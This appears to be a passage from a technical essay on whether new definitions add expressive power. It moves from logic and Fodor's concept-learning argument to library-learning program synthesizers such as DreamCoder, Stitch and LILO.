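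New names can also slow the search for programs that don't use them. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that background knowledge can never make the shortest description much longer, since a program can ignore it. But a search has to divide its time among all the available names. If one new name gets 1/1,024 of the probability at each choice, the old primitives become about 0.1% less likely, which hardly matters. If a thousand new names get that much each, the old primitives share the remaining 2.3%. Each use of an old primitive then takes about 5.4 more bits, and a program made of ten of them is 54 bits longer. U_bad is an extreme case, since its one-bit name for a useless string doubles the time needed to find everything else. For this reason, a library learner such as DreamCoder has to count the size of its library as well as the length of the programs written with it.

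### Where the theorem doesn't apply

Without recursion, the toy language cannot express the length of a list, so it cannot express an interpreter for the version with recursion either. No constant c therefore exists, and adding recursion extends the system's span.

Some researchers choose a limited language on purpose. In *LT²C²*, Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) wanted to measure the patterns in short sequences of 0s and 1s that people wrote while trying to be random. A measure based on a universal machine would also count patterns that people don't notice. For example, the first 40 binary digits of π look random to people, although a fairly short program can compute as many digits as anyone wants. The researchers therefore designed a language with simple operations such as printing and repeating. It can produce any sequence, and a computer can quickly calculate a sequence's exact complexity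 in it. But the language cannot calculate π, so it would have to spell out most of the digits, and its description would exceed a universal machine's by an amount that grows with the number of digits. Measured in this language, the sequences that people produced were simpler than those from a random number generator.

The factor of 2^c also depends on the system trying programs roughly in order of length. AM didn't do this, since it moved by making small edits to LISP definitions, and neither does neural network training. For such a system, a missing 40-bit definition might slow the search by much less than a factor of 2^40, or the system might never find the definition, and the invariance theorem doesn't determine which.

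## Whether a new definition can express anything new

In the toy language for lists, a system that has defined `second` can use it in another definition:

```
(second x) = (car (cdr x))
(third x)  = (second (cdr x))
```

Both are explicit definitions, so their right-hand sides contain only primitives and names that are already defined. Repeatedly replacing the newest name in an expression with its right-hand side eliminates both names. For example, `(third x)` becomes `(second (cdr x))` and then `(car (cdr (cdr x)))`. Each right-hand side contains only primitives and older names, so the process always ends, leaving an expression made entirely of primitives. The system could have written that expression before it had either name. The same is true of any abstraction it introduces by explicit definition.

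Logicians require that a definition express nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives two criteria for this. Eliminability means that every formula containing the new term has an equivalent without it. Conservativeness means that adding the definition does not make any new statements in the old vocabulary provable. An expanded language or theory that meets the second criterion is called a conservative extension of the old one.

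A careless definition can fail both criteria. Suppose G(x) means "x is greater than y and less than 10", without specifying y. G(5) is then true if y is 3 and false if y is 7, which gives a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. If the definition says "greater than 3" instead, it meets both criteria. G then adds no new proposition, though according to the encyclopedia it may add a concept, because many logical languages have no single term for "between 3 and 10" until someone defines one.

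### What the short form saves

Take a language with nothing but the variable x and addition, and give it twenty definitions:

```
d1(x)  = x + x
d2(x)  = d1(x) + d1(x)
...
d20(x) = d19(x) + d19(x)
```

The twenty definitions take 98 symbols, ignoring brackets and left-hand sides, as for `sort`. Without them, `d20(x)` unfolds to 1,048,576 occurrences of x joined by plus signs. No shorter expression made only of x and + is equivalent, because any such expression equals x multiplied by the number of times x appears in it. A twenty-first definition would add five symbols and double the number of x's in the unfolded expression.

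Unfolding the definitions lengthens the expression this much only because the language has no local names. If it allowed "let a be x + x in a + a", a chain of twenty such steps would be about as short as the definitions. For two universal languages, the invariance theorem would also limit the gap in length to a constant. A language with only x and + is far from universal, so the gap grows without limit.

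Lemmas save even more in proofs. A lemma is a statement that a mathematician proves once and then uses wherever it helps. Logicians call the rule that permits this "cut". In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen proved a result called cut elimination: any proof in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") can be rewritten without cut, so lemmas add nothing to what can be proved in that logic.

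The rewritten proofs can be extremely long. Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, constructed a series of formulas about a relation P(a, b, c), read as "a + 2^b = c". Each formula assumes that every number has a successor and that adding 2^b twice gives the same result as adding 2^(b+1) once. It then concludes that certain numbers exist, some of them very large. In formula number 6, they are 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2^65,536, and 2^(2^65,536).

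With lemmas, proof length grows only in proportion to the formula's number, and formula 6 needs at most 253 sequents, which are roughly lines of proof. Without lemmas, proof length eventually exceeds any fixed number of stacked exponentials. Orevkov also considers resolution, a method of automated proof whose intermediate results have a very simple form. For formula 6, resolution needs at least 10^19,200 intermediate results.

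Under the reading above, the difference fairly clearly comes from how each proof reaches the huge exponents. A proof without lemmas has to apply the assumptions to one number after another. The short proof uses general statements about whole classes of numbers, and each statement takes it up another level of the tower. Richard Statman proved a similar result at about the same time. *Upper bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1984) shows that the growth is at most a tower of exponentials with one level for each different sequent in the original proof.

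### When a construct is more than an abbreviation

Any two universal programming languages can compute the same functions, so comparing what they compute doesn't explain why programmers care which features a language has. Felleisen's *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages* proposes a stricter test, based on how much of a program has to change when a feature is removed.

Some features need only a local change:

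```
repeat s until e    becomes    s; while not e do s
```

Felleisen calls a construct "macro-expressible" if one fixed template can replace it everywhere without changing the rest of the program or the cases in which the program finishes. A weaker notion, "expressible", allows the replacement to depend on what is inside the construct. The construct `let`, which gives a local name to an expression, is macro-expressible in an untyped language. In one typed language that Felleisen considers, it is only expressible, because the same name may stand for values of different types in different places. Removing the `let` then requires copying the named expression into each of those places. If the copies contain further `let`s, the program can grow in the same way as `d20`.

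Assignment, the command that changes the value of a variable, fails the test. Consider two pieces of code. One calls f(0), discards the result, and calls f(0) again, while the other calls f(0) once. In a language without assignment they are interchangeable. With assignment, f can redefine itself during the first call so that the second call never finishes. Felleisen proves that if a new construct can distinguish two pieces of code that used to be interchangeable, no template can express it. (The converse is false, so passing this check doesn't show that a construct is an abbreviation.)

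Programmers can still do without assignment, but they have to reorganize the program. Felleisen's example is a procedure that counts how often other parts of the program call it. Assignment lets the procedure keep a private counter. Otherwise, the rest of the program has to track the count, with extra code at every call. From cases like this, Felleisen conjectures that programs in more expressive languages contain fewer repeated patterns. This remains a conjecture partly because he has no precise definition of a pattern.

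If a translation could change the whole program, it could encode the program as a number and run an interpreter on it, as in the proof of the invariance theorem. Every universal language would then express every feature. Felleisen's ranking therefore concerns how programs are organized, and two languages with the same span can rank differently. A system that only stores named functions never moves up this ranking, however large its library grows. To get the effect of assignment, it would have to pass the extra values throughout the program, or write an interpreter and then program in the interpreted language.

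### Vocabulary that no old phrase can replace

Some additions to a language are conservative without being eliminable. A first-order language whose only symbol besides variables, connectives and quantifiers is "=" can state that there are at least two things, at least three, and so on. Stating that there are infinitely many takes infinitely many of these sentences, because any finite number of them are also true of a large enough finite collection. No other finite set of sentences in the language works either.

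We can now add the symbol "<" and one sentence, which states that < is an ordering in which everything has something above it. Only an infinite collection can satisfy this sentence, and every infinite collection has such an ordering, so the sentence replaces an infinite list without adding any further facts about the old vocabulary. The old language cannot define <, because identity alone doesn't determine which of two things comes first.

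In 1952, the logician Stephen Kleene proved that, for a very wide range of theories, adding new predicates allows a finite set of axioms to replace an infinite one. Zach's *Finite Axiomatizability of Theories in the Predicate Calculus Using Additional Predicate Symbols* gives the example of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It includes a separate axiom of induction for every formula, and no finite set of axioms in the same vocabulary has the same consequences. A finite set does exist if extra predicates are allowed. These predicates express enough arithmetic to describe the theory's own sentences, and one of them means "true". A final axiom states that all the original axioms are true.

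The theorem applies to any theory whose consequences a computer could list and which has no finite models. Craig and Vaught's *Finite Axiomatizability using additional predicates* (1958) compares Kleene's version with one about models, and Pakhomov and Visser's *On a Question of Krajewski's* (2017) reproves Craig and Vaught's stronger result with a single new two-place predicate. One-place predicates are not always enough. Pakhomov and Visser note that with only identity and one-place predicates, any sentence that is true of some infinite collection is also true of some finite one. So in the example above, no list of properties of single objects could have replaced <.

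Kleene's theorem is one motive for predicate invention in inductive logic programming, where programs learn logical rules from examples. Some invented predicates only save space. A program with the predicates "mother" and "father" needs 1,024 rules to define an ancestor ten generations back, if each rule describes one line of descent. If it first invents "parent", which takes two rules, it needs only one more.

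Other invented predicates let a program express rules it could not write without them. Suppose a program has "parent", "king" and "poet", and has to learn which people have both a king and a poet among their ancestors. A rule that uses only these predicates follows a fixed number of parent links, so it misses more distant ancestors. A rule may also refer to the property being learned, as in "x qualifies if a parent of x does". But this only passes the full property from parent to child, and the program has no way to record that it has found a king but not yet a poet. If it invents "ancestor", it can write the answer as one rule.

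The definition of "ancestor" refers to itself: a parent is an ancestor, and so is any parent of an ancestor. Replacing the name with its definition brings the name back, so the substitution never ends. Recursive definitions like this one widened the range of what the toy language could express.

But recursion doesn't always add power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of exponentiation in Peano arithmetic, defined by m^0 = 1 and m^(n+1) = m^n × m. The second equation uses exponentiation to define itself, but Peano arithmetic also has an equivalent explicit definition. Roughly, the definition is that there is a number encoding the whole list 1, m, m² and so on, up to the answer. The toy language can't express "there is a number such that", so without recursion it can't use this method.

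### Fodor's argument

In all these cases, a logician or programmer who already understood the new term could supply it. Jerry Fodor argued that a learner cannot supply such a term for itself. Rule and Piantadosi distinguish three versions of his argument. The first, from 1975, is the most directly relevant to expressive power.

In a concept-learning experiment, people might see shapes of various sizes and colours and have to work out which ones are "daxes", where the answer is "small or red". They consider possible answers, compare them with the examples, and become more confident in some than in others. Fodor held that all concept learning has to work like this. The examples change how much the learner believes each hypothesis, but the learner has to be able to state the hypothesis first.

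Suppose "dax" expresses a new primitive concept, one that cannot be defined using the learner's other concepts. The correct hypothesis has to pick out exactly the daxes, and the learner could state it only by using the concept it is supposed to be acquiring, because a concept that could be stated in other terms would not be primitive. Learning therefore never increases expressive power.

In 1981, Fodor went further and argued that attempts to define everyday concepts in simpler terms nearly always fail, so most concepts with a one-word name, even CARBURETOR, must be primitive and therefore innate. By 2008, he was arguing that not even GREEN OR TRIANGULAR can be learned, since anyone who considers it as a hypothesis is already thinking it. But both arguments need extra assumptions about what counts as a definition and what counts as having a concept.

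The 1975 argument is correct about a machine that searches through the expressions of a fixed language, as the toy system does, because whatever it returns will be an expression in that language. The weak point is the premise that a system can learn only by testing hypotheses. Fodor accepted that people might acquire concepts in other ways, such as brain surgery or a blow to the head, but he didn't count these as learning because the evidence would have no rational connection to the resulting concept. Adding recursion to the toy language is similar to brain surgery because a programmer makes the change from outside the system.

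Susan Carey gives the example of the indigo bunting, a migratory bird that learns to navigate by watching the night sky. A bunting raised in a planetarium with the wrong stars may be disoriented for life. Carey counts this learning as producing a new representation, but Rule and Piantadosi suspect that the bird is only adjusting one it was born with.

Pointing is another possible exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if someone says "let the insect on that branch be called Charlie", the language may gain a name for an insect it previously had no way to pick out. The definition works because the insect is there to point to. The new name extends what the language can refer to, but it doesn't give the speaker any new computations.

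### What the replies establish

Carey's main reply concerns whole numbers. On her account, children first memorize "one, two, three, four" as a list of sounds without numerical meanings. They also have representations of very small sets, which they match to the first few words. They then notice that each next word goes with one more object, and extend the pattern to the rest of the list. Carey calls this "Quinian bootstrapping" and argues that the resulting concepts go beyond anything the child could represent before.

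The difficulty is in the last step. A learner using the toy language without recursion could see the same pattern in lists of one, two and three items, but could still write only length functions with a cap. If a child can consider the hypothesis "every next word means one more", the child's language already had the resources for all the whole numbers. The philosopher Georges Rey makes roughly this objection. He grants that bootstrapping may increase the expressive power a child can actually use, but denies that it changes what the child's system could express in principle. Rule and Piantadosi reply that Rey's notion of innateness seems empty. They also note that Carey doesn't specify which analogies a child can form, so her account can't show that the concepts were previously out of reach.

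Steven Piantadosi's own reply, in a 2021 paper called *The Computational Origin of Representation*, starts from a very small base language. It has two symbols, which rearrange whatever comes after them:

```
K x y   →  x
S x y z →  x z (y z)
```

These rules can express every computable function, though neither symbol means anything like "true" or "two". K returns the first of two things. S K returns the second:

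```
S K x y  →  K y (x y)  →  y
```

A learner can therefore use K as "true" and S K as "false". "If p then a else b" becomes `p a b`, so the learner doesn't need the toy language's primitive `if`. Piantadosi's program takes a few facts about how unfamiliar symbols behave and looks for combinations of S and K that behave the same way. According to Rule and Piantadosi, it has learned the structure of counting, hierarchies and quantifiers such as "all".

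This is a good reply to the claim that most everyday concepts must be innate, because even a basic logical concept can have parts that are not everyday concepts. It doesn't refute the 1975 argument, since S and K could express every computable function from the outset. It also assumes that a symbol which behaves like "true" in every relevant way expresses truth, a theory of meaning that Fodor rejected.

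Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, questions whether a learner must already have a concept to test a hypothesis that uses it. Many models of learning generate hypotheses at random, so a learner might produce the right one once by luck without being able to produce it again when needed. Until the learner stores the hypothesis under a name, it arguably doesn't have the concept. This avoids Fodor's circle, but it expands only the set of hypotheses the learner can reliably use, not the set of possible hypotheses.

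Limits on memory make this gain much larger. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time. If it can name a group of symbols, it can express things that would otherwise take six or more. In the language with only x and +, such a mind could write nothing longer than `x + x + x` without naming anything. But each of the twenty doubling definitions has at most five symbols on its right-hand side, so by naming one result at a time, the mind could reach `d20`, which expands to 1,048,576 x's. Fodor accepted that looser limits on memory might let a mind express more, but he thought this theoretically uninteresting because his argument was about minds with unlimited resources, which neither people nor programs have.

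## How DreamCoder learns a library and what the library buys

Someone had to choose which results to name on the way to `d20`, but DreamCoder, the system that Ellis and colleagues built, makes this choice automatically. People give it a base language and usually 100 to 200 tasks. Most tasks consist of a few examples, such as `[1 2 3] → [2 4 6]`, and a solution is a program that fits them. DreamCoder produces a library of new functions and a neural network that predicts which functions a new task is likely to need.

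### Waking, abstraction and dreaming

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases. If x is a task, ρ a program and L the library, the phases are:

```
Wake:         for each task x, find the program ρ_x that maximizes
                 P[x|ρ] × P[ρ|L]
Abstraction:  find the library L that maximizes
                 P[L] × the product over all tasks x of
                        max { P[x|ρ] × P[ρ|L] : ρ is a refactoring of ρ_x }
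Dreaming:     train a network Q so that Q(ρ|x) approximates P[ρ|x,L]
```

In the wake phase, the library stays fixed while DreamCoder searches for programs. P[x|ρ] measures how well program ρ explains task x. For input-output examples, it is 1 if the program gets them all right and 0 otherwise. P[ρ|L] is the program's probability under library L before DreamCoder considers the task, and it depends on the choices that make up the program. With 16 equally likely functions, each choice would take 4 bits, so a program with five choices would have a probability of 2^−20. This works like Solomonoff's weighting of programs by length, except that the reference machine changes whenever the library does. DreamCoder tries programs in the order set by the network and keeps up to five solutions per task.

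In the abstraction phase, the solutions stay fixed and the library changes. A refactoring is a different way of writing the same program. Taking logarithms turns the abstraction formula into a description length, which DreamCoder minimizes:

```
−log₂ P[L]  +  sum over x of  min ( −log₂ P[x|ρ] − log₂ P[ρ|L] )
```

The term before the plus sign is the description length of the library, and the rest is the description length of the solutions written with it. A new function is worth adding if it shortens the solutions by more than it lengthens the library. In the conference version of the paper, Ellis and colleagues make P[L] fall exponentially with the total size of the library's functions, at a rate they set by hand.

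The dreaming phase trains the network. Half of the training examples are "replays" of tasks DreamCoder has already solved. The other half are "fantasies", which it makes by assembling random programs from the library and running them to get new tasks. DreamCoder then searches for the most probable solution to each fantasy task, which may be simpler than the random program that produced it, and trains the network to predict that solution. The network learns to concentrate its predictions on one of many equivalent programs. In a small test with addition, 0 and 1, 2.5% of the programs it generated added a zero, compared with 37.4% under an older training method.

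### How two solutions become `map`

Programmers use a function called `map` to apply some other function to every item in a list. DreamCoder can extract it from the solutions to two tasks: doubling each item and subtracting one from each. In the notation of the toy language, the solutions are:

```
(double x)   = (if (= x nil) nil
                   (cons (+ (car x) (car x)) (double (cdr x))))
(decrease x) = (if (= x nil) nil
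                   (cons (- (car x) 1) (decrease (cdr x))))
```

Apart from their names, they differ only in `(+ (car x) (car x))` and `(- (car x) 1)`. The obvious approach is to leave a gap there and store the rest as a function. This fails because both of the missing pieces mention `x`, which stands for a shorter list at every step of the recursion, so nobody can fill the gap from outside. DreamCoder gets around this by rewriting each piece as a function applied to the current item:

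```
(+ (car x) (car x))   becomes   ((λ (z) (+ z z)) (car x))
(- (car x) 1)         becomes   ((λ (z) (- z 1)) (car x))
```

Here `(λ (z) (+ z z))` is a function without a name that adds its input to itself. It doesn't mention `x`, so it can be an input to a more general function:

```
(map f x) = (if (= x nil) nil
                (cons (f (car x)) (map f (cdr x))))
```

Unlike the toy language, DreamCoder's language lets a function take another function as an input.

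Is `map` worth storing? Counting symbols as for `sort`, the original definitions take 14 and 13 symbols, or 27 in total. With `map`, each solution takes 7 symbols and the definition of `map` takes 13, which is also 27. So `map` only breaks even on two tasks, but it saves about six symbols on every similar task after that. (DreamCoder measures probabilities rather than counting symbols, so its own break-even point will be different.)

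The hard part is finding the right way to rewrite the solutions. Even `(+ 5 5)` can be written in four ways as the body of a function whose input `z` is 5: `(+ 5 5)`, `(+ z 5)`, `(+ 5 z)` and `(+ z z)`. Ellis and colleagues estimate that the two list programs have about 10^14 possible refactorings, which would take centuries to list.

DreamCoder stores the possible rewrites of its solutions in a structure with about 10^6 nodes, which it can build in minutes. The structure records choices instead of finished programs. The tree `(+ {5 or z} {5 or z})` covers all four versions of the sum, and 47 independent two-way choices could cover 10^14 programs. For each candidate library, DreamCoder then extracts the shortest version of every solution, counting each library function as one symbol. The structure still grows exponentially with the number of rewriting steps, so the researchers limited these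 to three.

### Why the library and the network work better together

Search takes roughly breadth to the power of depth. The library reduces the depth, while the network reduces the breadth. Take an invented case in which a solution needs 12 steps in the base language, with 20 plausible choices at each. Suppose that a library adds ten functions but cuts the solution to five steps, and that a network can narrow the choices to four without ever excluding the right one. At 5,000 programs a second, the search would take:

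| | Breadth | Depth | Programs to try | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 12 | 4.1 × 10^15 | 26,000 years |
| Library only | 30 | 5 | 24 million | 81 minutes |
| Network only | 4 | 12 | 17 million | 56 minutes |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 1,024 | 0.2 seconds |

In practice, the network also needs the library to learn. One of DreamCoder's domains was drawing pictures with a simulated pen. Before it had a library, most of the random programs it generated drew a single line segment, which gave the network little to learn from. After 20 cycles, the random programs drew complex figures that combined parts from many earlier solutions. The improved network then solved more tasks, which supplied more material for the library.

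### What DreamCoder solved

The list-processing experiment had 218 problems with 15 examples each, split evenly between training and testing. DreamCoder added about 20 functions to its library. It first learned `filter`, which keeps only the items that pass a test. It used `filter` to build a function that finds the largest item in a list, then used that function to build one that finds the nth largest. After six cycles, it could sort a list by finding the nth largest item for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

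The sorting program makes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Replacing every library function with its definition gives a program with 32 calls to the original primitives. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find that version. As with `smaller` and `least` in the toy language, the speed-up depended on other tasks for which the intermediate functions were useful.

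DreamCoder trained on 128 automatically generated text-editing tasks and was tested on 108 problems from a 2017 competition. A typical task is to turn "Alan Turing" into "A.T." and then do the same for other names. Before training, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of the test problems within ten minutes each. Afterwards it solved 79.6%, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Under the competition's limit of an hour on eight processors, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the 82.4% of the best competitor, CVC4. DreamCoder used one learned library for all the problems, although the competition supplies a separate handmade set of primitives for each.

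A library can also change which solution DreamCoder selects. In another domain, the task was to infer a text pattern from five examples, such as phone numbers of the form (715) 967-2697. The full system inferred the correct pattern of digits, brackets and hyphen. A version that couldn't add to its library inferred a looser pattern, which allowed any character in place of the opening bracket or the hyphen, and so generated "?773) 726-6866". Both patterns fit the examples, but without the library the exact one probably required too long a program.

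The physics experiment tested whether DreamCoder could work without primitives designed for physics. It started with arithmetic and a few general list functions, including `map` and `fold` (which combines all the items of a list into one result). It had to find 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. DreamCoder first built vector operations, such as addition and length. Later it built a general inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force.

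DreamCoder learned 93% of the laws in eight cycles in the best of five runs, and Ellis and colleagues report an average of 84.3%. The experiment held out no laws, so it shows that DreamCoder could find compact formulas for data from known physics. DreamCoder had no examples of anything beyond those 60 laws and identities, just as Lenat's program could never discover relativity from a Newtonian simulator.

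Finally, the researchers also took away `map` and `fold`, leaving only a dozen primitives from the LISP of 1959, such as `car`, `cdr`, `cons`, `if` and `+`, and a way for functions to call themselves. The tasks were 20 exercises typical of introductory programming courses, and DreamCoder solved them all in about five days on 64 processors. It reinvented `fold` and then its counterpart `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value, and used these two to define the rest of its library, including `map` and `length`. The researchers left out the neural network because 20 tasks were too few for it to be useful.

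### Which parts were responsible

Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of DreamCoder with parts missing on held-out tasks from six domains. In every domain, the full system solved at least as many tasks as the best alternative. The difference was largest for drawing and for building towers out of simulated blocks, where the full system solved nearly all the tasks, while the version without the network and the version without library learning each solved less than 60%.

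DreamCoder's ability to refactor its solutions also mattered. DreamCoder descends from Exploration-Compression (EC), which stored pieces of code that appeared more than once. EC², the subject of *Learning Libraries of Subroutines for Neurally–Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (2018), added a neural network and could store templates with gaps in them. Neither system could rewrite its solutions to expose a pattern like the one behind `map`. On the 20 LISP exercises, EC² built a library of 14 functions, compared with DreamCoder's 11, but they were less general and it failed on the harder tasks. In physics, where the patterns were easier to see, it did almost as well as DreamCoder, with an average of 81.1%.

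The researchers also tried storing every solution whole. This did no better than the full system in any domain, which suggests that finding parts to share between solutions matters more than remembering the solutions themselves.

A library is deeper when its functions call other learned functions, which call others in turn. Depth correlated strongly with the share of tasks solved (r = 0.79, where 1 is perfect), and more strongly than the number of functions did. But each data point is one cycle of one run, and later cycles had both deeper libraries and more training. Solving more tasks also gives DreamCoder more code to build a deeper library from. So the correlation doesn't show how much depth itself helps, and the experiments that removed whole parts of DreamCoder are better evidence.

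### More reach, but the same span

Learning a library did not expand what DreamCoder can express, because every function it stores is defined in terms of earlier ones and can be replaced by its definition. Ellis and colleagues say that equivalent programs could in principle be written in the starting language, but that they would be too complex to find in a reasonable time. The 32-call sorting program is an example.

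In the LISP experiment, the range of functions DreamCoder could express came from a primitive called the Y combinator, which lets a function call itself. The researchers note that this is enough, in principle, to express any recursive function. Without it, DreamCoder could not have learned a general `length` function, however many cycles it ran.

ShapeCoder, a library learner for shapes, has a similar limit. According to *shapeCoder supplemental*, it cannot discover functions that choose between alternatives, because its wake phase never uses operators such as "if/else". The abstraction phase can only shorten programs that the wake phase has written, so it has no examples of such choices to learn from.

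People also supplied a good deal besides the span:

- **Primitives.** The list-processing language included tests for prime and square numbers. AM had to arrive at primes by itself.
- **Types.** These are categories such as "number" and "list of numbers", and they rule out meaningless combinations from the start.
- **Tasks.** Ellis and colleagues write that the tasks should range from easy to hard and call for the same abstractions throughout. Easy list problems would not help with hard problems about graphs.
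- **The scoring rule.** The researchers chose how heavily to penalize large libraries and how many steps of rewriting to allow.
- **The network's design.** For drawings, they used a type of network suited to images.

DreamCoder still depends on tasks that people provide. Its fantasies train the network, but the abstraction phase takes functions only from solutions to those tasks. AM, despite its faults, could investigate a concept that nobody had asked about. Ellis and colleagues regard agents that generate their own problems as an important next step and describe learning a language's data types and design patterns as an open problem.

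Ellis and colleagues are also doubtful about starting from as little as they did in the LISP experiment, which used roughly a year of processor time to rediscover functions that any modern programming language already includes. They would rather give future systems richer starting material, such as standard programming libraries or physics simulators. This would save a lot of computing time, but people would have to choose more of the vocabulary. Some later systems, such as LILO, have a language model propose code.

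### Faster compression and what it rewards

DreamCoder's refactoring method becomes impractical for large collections of long programs. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a faster tool called Stitch, which skips most of the rewriting. Stitch starts with an empty template and fills it in one piece at a time, checking at each step where it matches the existing programs.

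In one of their examples, three short programs contain these expressions:

```
(+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2))
(+ 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x)))
(+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1)))
```

The template `(+ 3 ??)`, where `??` is a gap, fits in four places, one of them inside the second expression. These four pieces of code contain 24 symbols in total, so filling the gap can save at most 24. If Stitch has already found a function that saves more, it can discard every template made by filling this gap. Otherwise it continues, here reaching `(+ 3 (* a b))`, which fits in three places. That function saves two symbols at each place and takes five to define, for a net gain of one.

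Bowers and colleagues ran Stitch on solutions saved from DreamCoder's experiments. It compressed them about as well as DreamCoder had, or better, and it ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster with about a hundredth of the memory. On eight larger sets of graphics programs, Stitch took between 0.2 seconds and a minute, while DreamCoder ran out of time. Other program-writing systems can use Stitch too. *AbstractBeam* (2024), for example, adds library learning to a synthesizer that builds programs from the bottom up.

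What Stitch finds on its own depends on how the programs are written. It cannot extract `map` from the two list programs unless another method rewrites them first, and it cannot detect that `(* 2 8)` and `(* 7 2)` both double a number. Bowers and colleagues therefore also tried doing a little rewriting before running Stitch. This let it find many more functions in under 2% of the time a purely rewriting-based method took.

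A tool called babble gets around the problem by using equations that people supply. Given the rule that X + Y = Y + X, it can see that 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 both add one to something. Cao, Kunkel and colleagues (2022), in *babble*, tested it on 250 drawings of nuts and bolts. Some of the drawing programs contained pointless steps, such as scaling a figure by a factor of 1, so the researchers also made a cleaned-up version without them:

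| Drawing programs | Original size | Compressed without equations | Compressed with equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 19,009 | 2,059 | 1,744 |
| Pointless steps removed | 18,259 | 2,215 | 1,744 |

Without equations, the shorter programs compressed to a longer result. The pointless steps had made unscaled shapes look like scaled ones, so one function could cover both. With seven equations, one of them presumably for scaling by 1, babble reached the same size from either version. On DreamCoder's benchmarks, it compressed better than DreamCoder and ran 10 to 100 times faster.

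These results are about compression, and neither comparison shows that a system with the faster tool would solve more new tasks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to say which abstraction is "best", and they use size as their measure because DreamCoder did. Minimizing size makes sense because shorter programs are often easier to find, and counting the library's size discourages functions that are useful only once.

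But compression favors a function only if it shortens solutions the system already has, so `smaller` won't be stored just because it will be useful for sorting later. AM could keep a concept that its heuristics rated as interesting even if it hadn't been used yet, though this was less reliable. DreamCoder's success on held-out tasks suggests that functions that shortened old solutions also tend to help with new tasks when those resemble the old ones, as they did in its experiments.

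### The same learner with different base languages

The choice of primitives would hardly matter if library learning could make up for any poor choice. In *MathDSL*, Anupam, Bowers and colleagues (2024) gave DreamCoder three base languages for solving linear equations, with Stitch as its compressor. They ran each version for 25 cycles, training it on 198 types of equation and testing it on 86 others.

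| Base language | Test equations solved |
|---|---|
| ConPoLeDSL: the moves available to an earlier equation solver, ConPoLe | 9 of 86 (10.5%) |
| LemmaDSL: the same moves, plus 15 abstractions from another system, Lemma | 30 of 86 (34.9%) |
| MathDSL: a new language designed for DreamCoder | 78 of 86 (90.7%) |

ConPoLe itself, which learned by reinforcement to choose one move at a time, solved 72 of the same 86 equations. Its moves were therefore enough to solve most of them, so the score in the first row is low mainly because DreamCoder failed to find solutions that exist. Anupam and colleagues explain that each move changes an equation only slightly, which makes complete solutions long and hard to find. MathDSL's primitives do more at once. For instance, `simplify` can combine constants, remove terms such as "+ 0", and cancel A/A.

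The 15 extra abstractions more than tripled the number of equations solved, which shows how much a good library can help. DreamCoder could invent similar abstractions from ConPoLe's moves, but it did not find enough of them in 25 cycles. It solved only 7% of its training equations with those moves, so its abstraction phase had very few solutions to work with. A bad base language can therefore prevent a library learner from building a useful library.

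In *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, Balogh (2026) applied DreamCoder's library learning outside conventional programming, to descriptions of everyday events. Roger Schank had proposed in the 1970s that all events could be broken down into about 11 basic actions, such as ATRANS, the transfer of possession. Schank chose these actions by hand, and Balogh wanted to know whether compression alone would produce the same list.

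Balogh's system represents an event as a set of changing facts, each in the form (John, has, book). It starts with four operators, which add a fact, remove one, change a value, or move a property from one person or thing to another. If John gives Mary a book, the general "move" operator needs four inputs: John, Mary, "has" and the book. Specifying the operator and these inputs takes 5 units. A specialized version with "has" built in takes 4 units per use and 5 to store, so it saves units overall from the sixth use. This version corresponds to Schank's ATRANS, and the system found counterparts to three more of Schank's actions in the same way.

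On two collections of real-world descriptions, the learned library could account for every event, while Schank's actions covered only 10% of one collection and 31% of the other. The library's full coverage was guaranteed before learning began, because the four starting operators could already express any change of facts, but learning made the descriptions shorter.

Many of its most common operators concerned changes in what people want or feel, which Schank's list leaves out. Libraries learned from one collection worked almost as well on the other, which Balogh takes as evidence that the operators reflect the structure of events themselves. But the representation explains at least part of these results. Balogh had converted both collections into the same format, with labels such as "wants" and "feels" on the facts. Each specialized operator is one of the four general ones with such a label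 built in.

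## Abstractions and skills proposed by language models

DreamCoder could store `map` only after its search had found solutions that contained the pattern. A language model can write `map` before it has solved any tasks, because its pretraining data includes many programs that use the function, along with documentation and tutorials.

Systems built on language models also differ in their base language. They write their abstractions in a full programming language such as Python, or as English instructions for the model to follow. Python can already express every computable function, so adding named functions can't extend its span. English instructions have no exact span, because what they achieve depends on the model that follows them.

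A library also saves less when a language model writes the programs. A language model is a bit like a reference machine on which every common procedure has a short program. "Sort the list" takes three words, while the toy language for lists needed 56 symbols. Storing a sorting function gains almost nothing, since the model could write another when needed. A stored abstraction helps only if the model would otherwise have had difficulty producing it or would not have tried using it.

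### The loop in early systems

In most of these systems, the model attempts a task, extracts something reusable from the attempt, names or describes it, and stores it. On later tasks, the system retrieves entries that look relevant for the model to reuse.

Researchers often call the entries skills and the store a skill library. The survey *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as having four parts: a test for when it applies, a procedure, a test for when to stop, and an interface through which an agent can call it. The procedure can be code, written instructions or a trained controller, and it can call other skills.

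Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, follows this loop closely. Like AM, it chooses its own tasks. The tasks get harder over time, and when Voyager succeeds at a new one, the code it wrote becomes a candidate skill.

LILO, from 2024, kept more of DreamCoder's method and still uses compression to select what enters the library. Its developers included Bowers and Olausson, who had worked on Stitch. A language model writes solutions, Stitch finds the code they share, and the model gives each new function a name and a description. Descriptive names make the functions easier for both people and the model to use.

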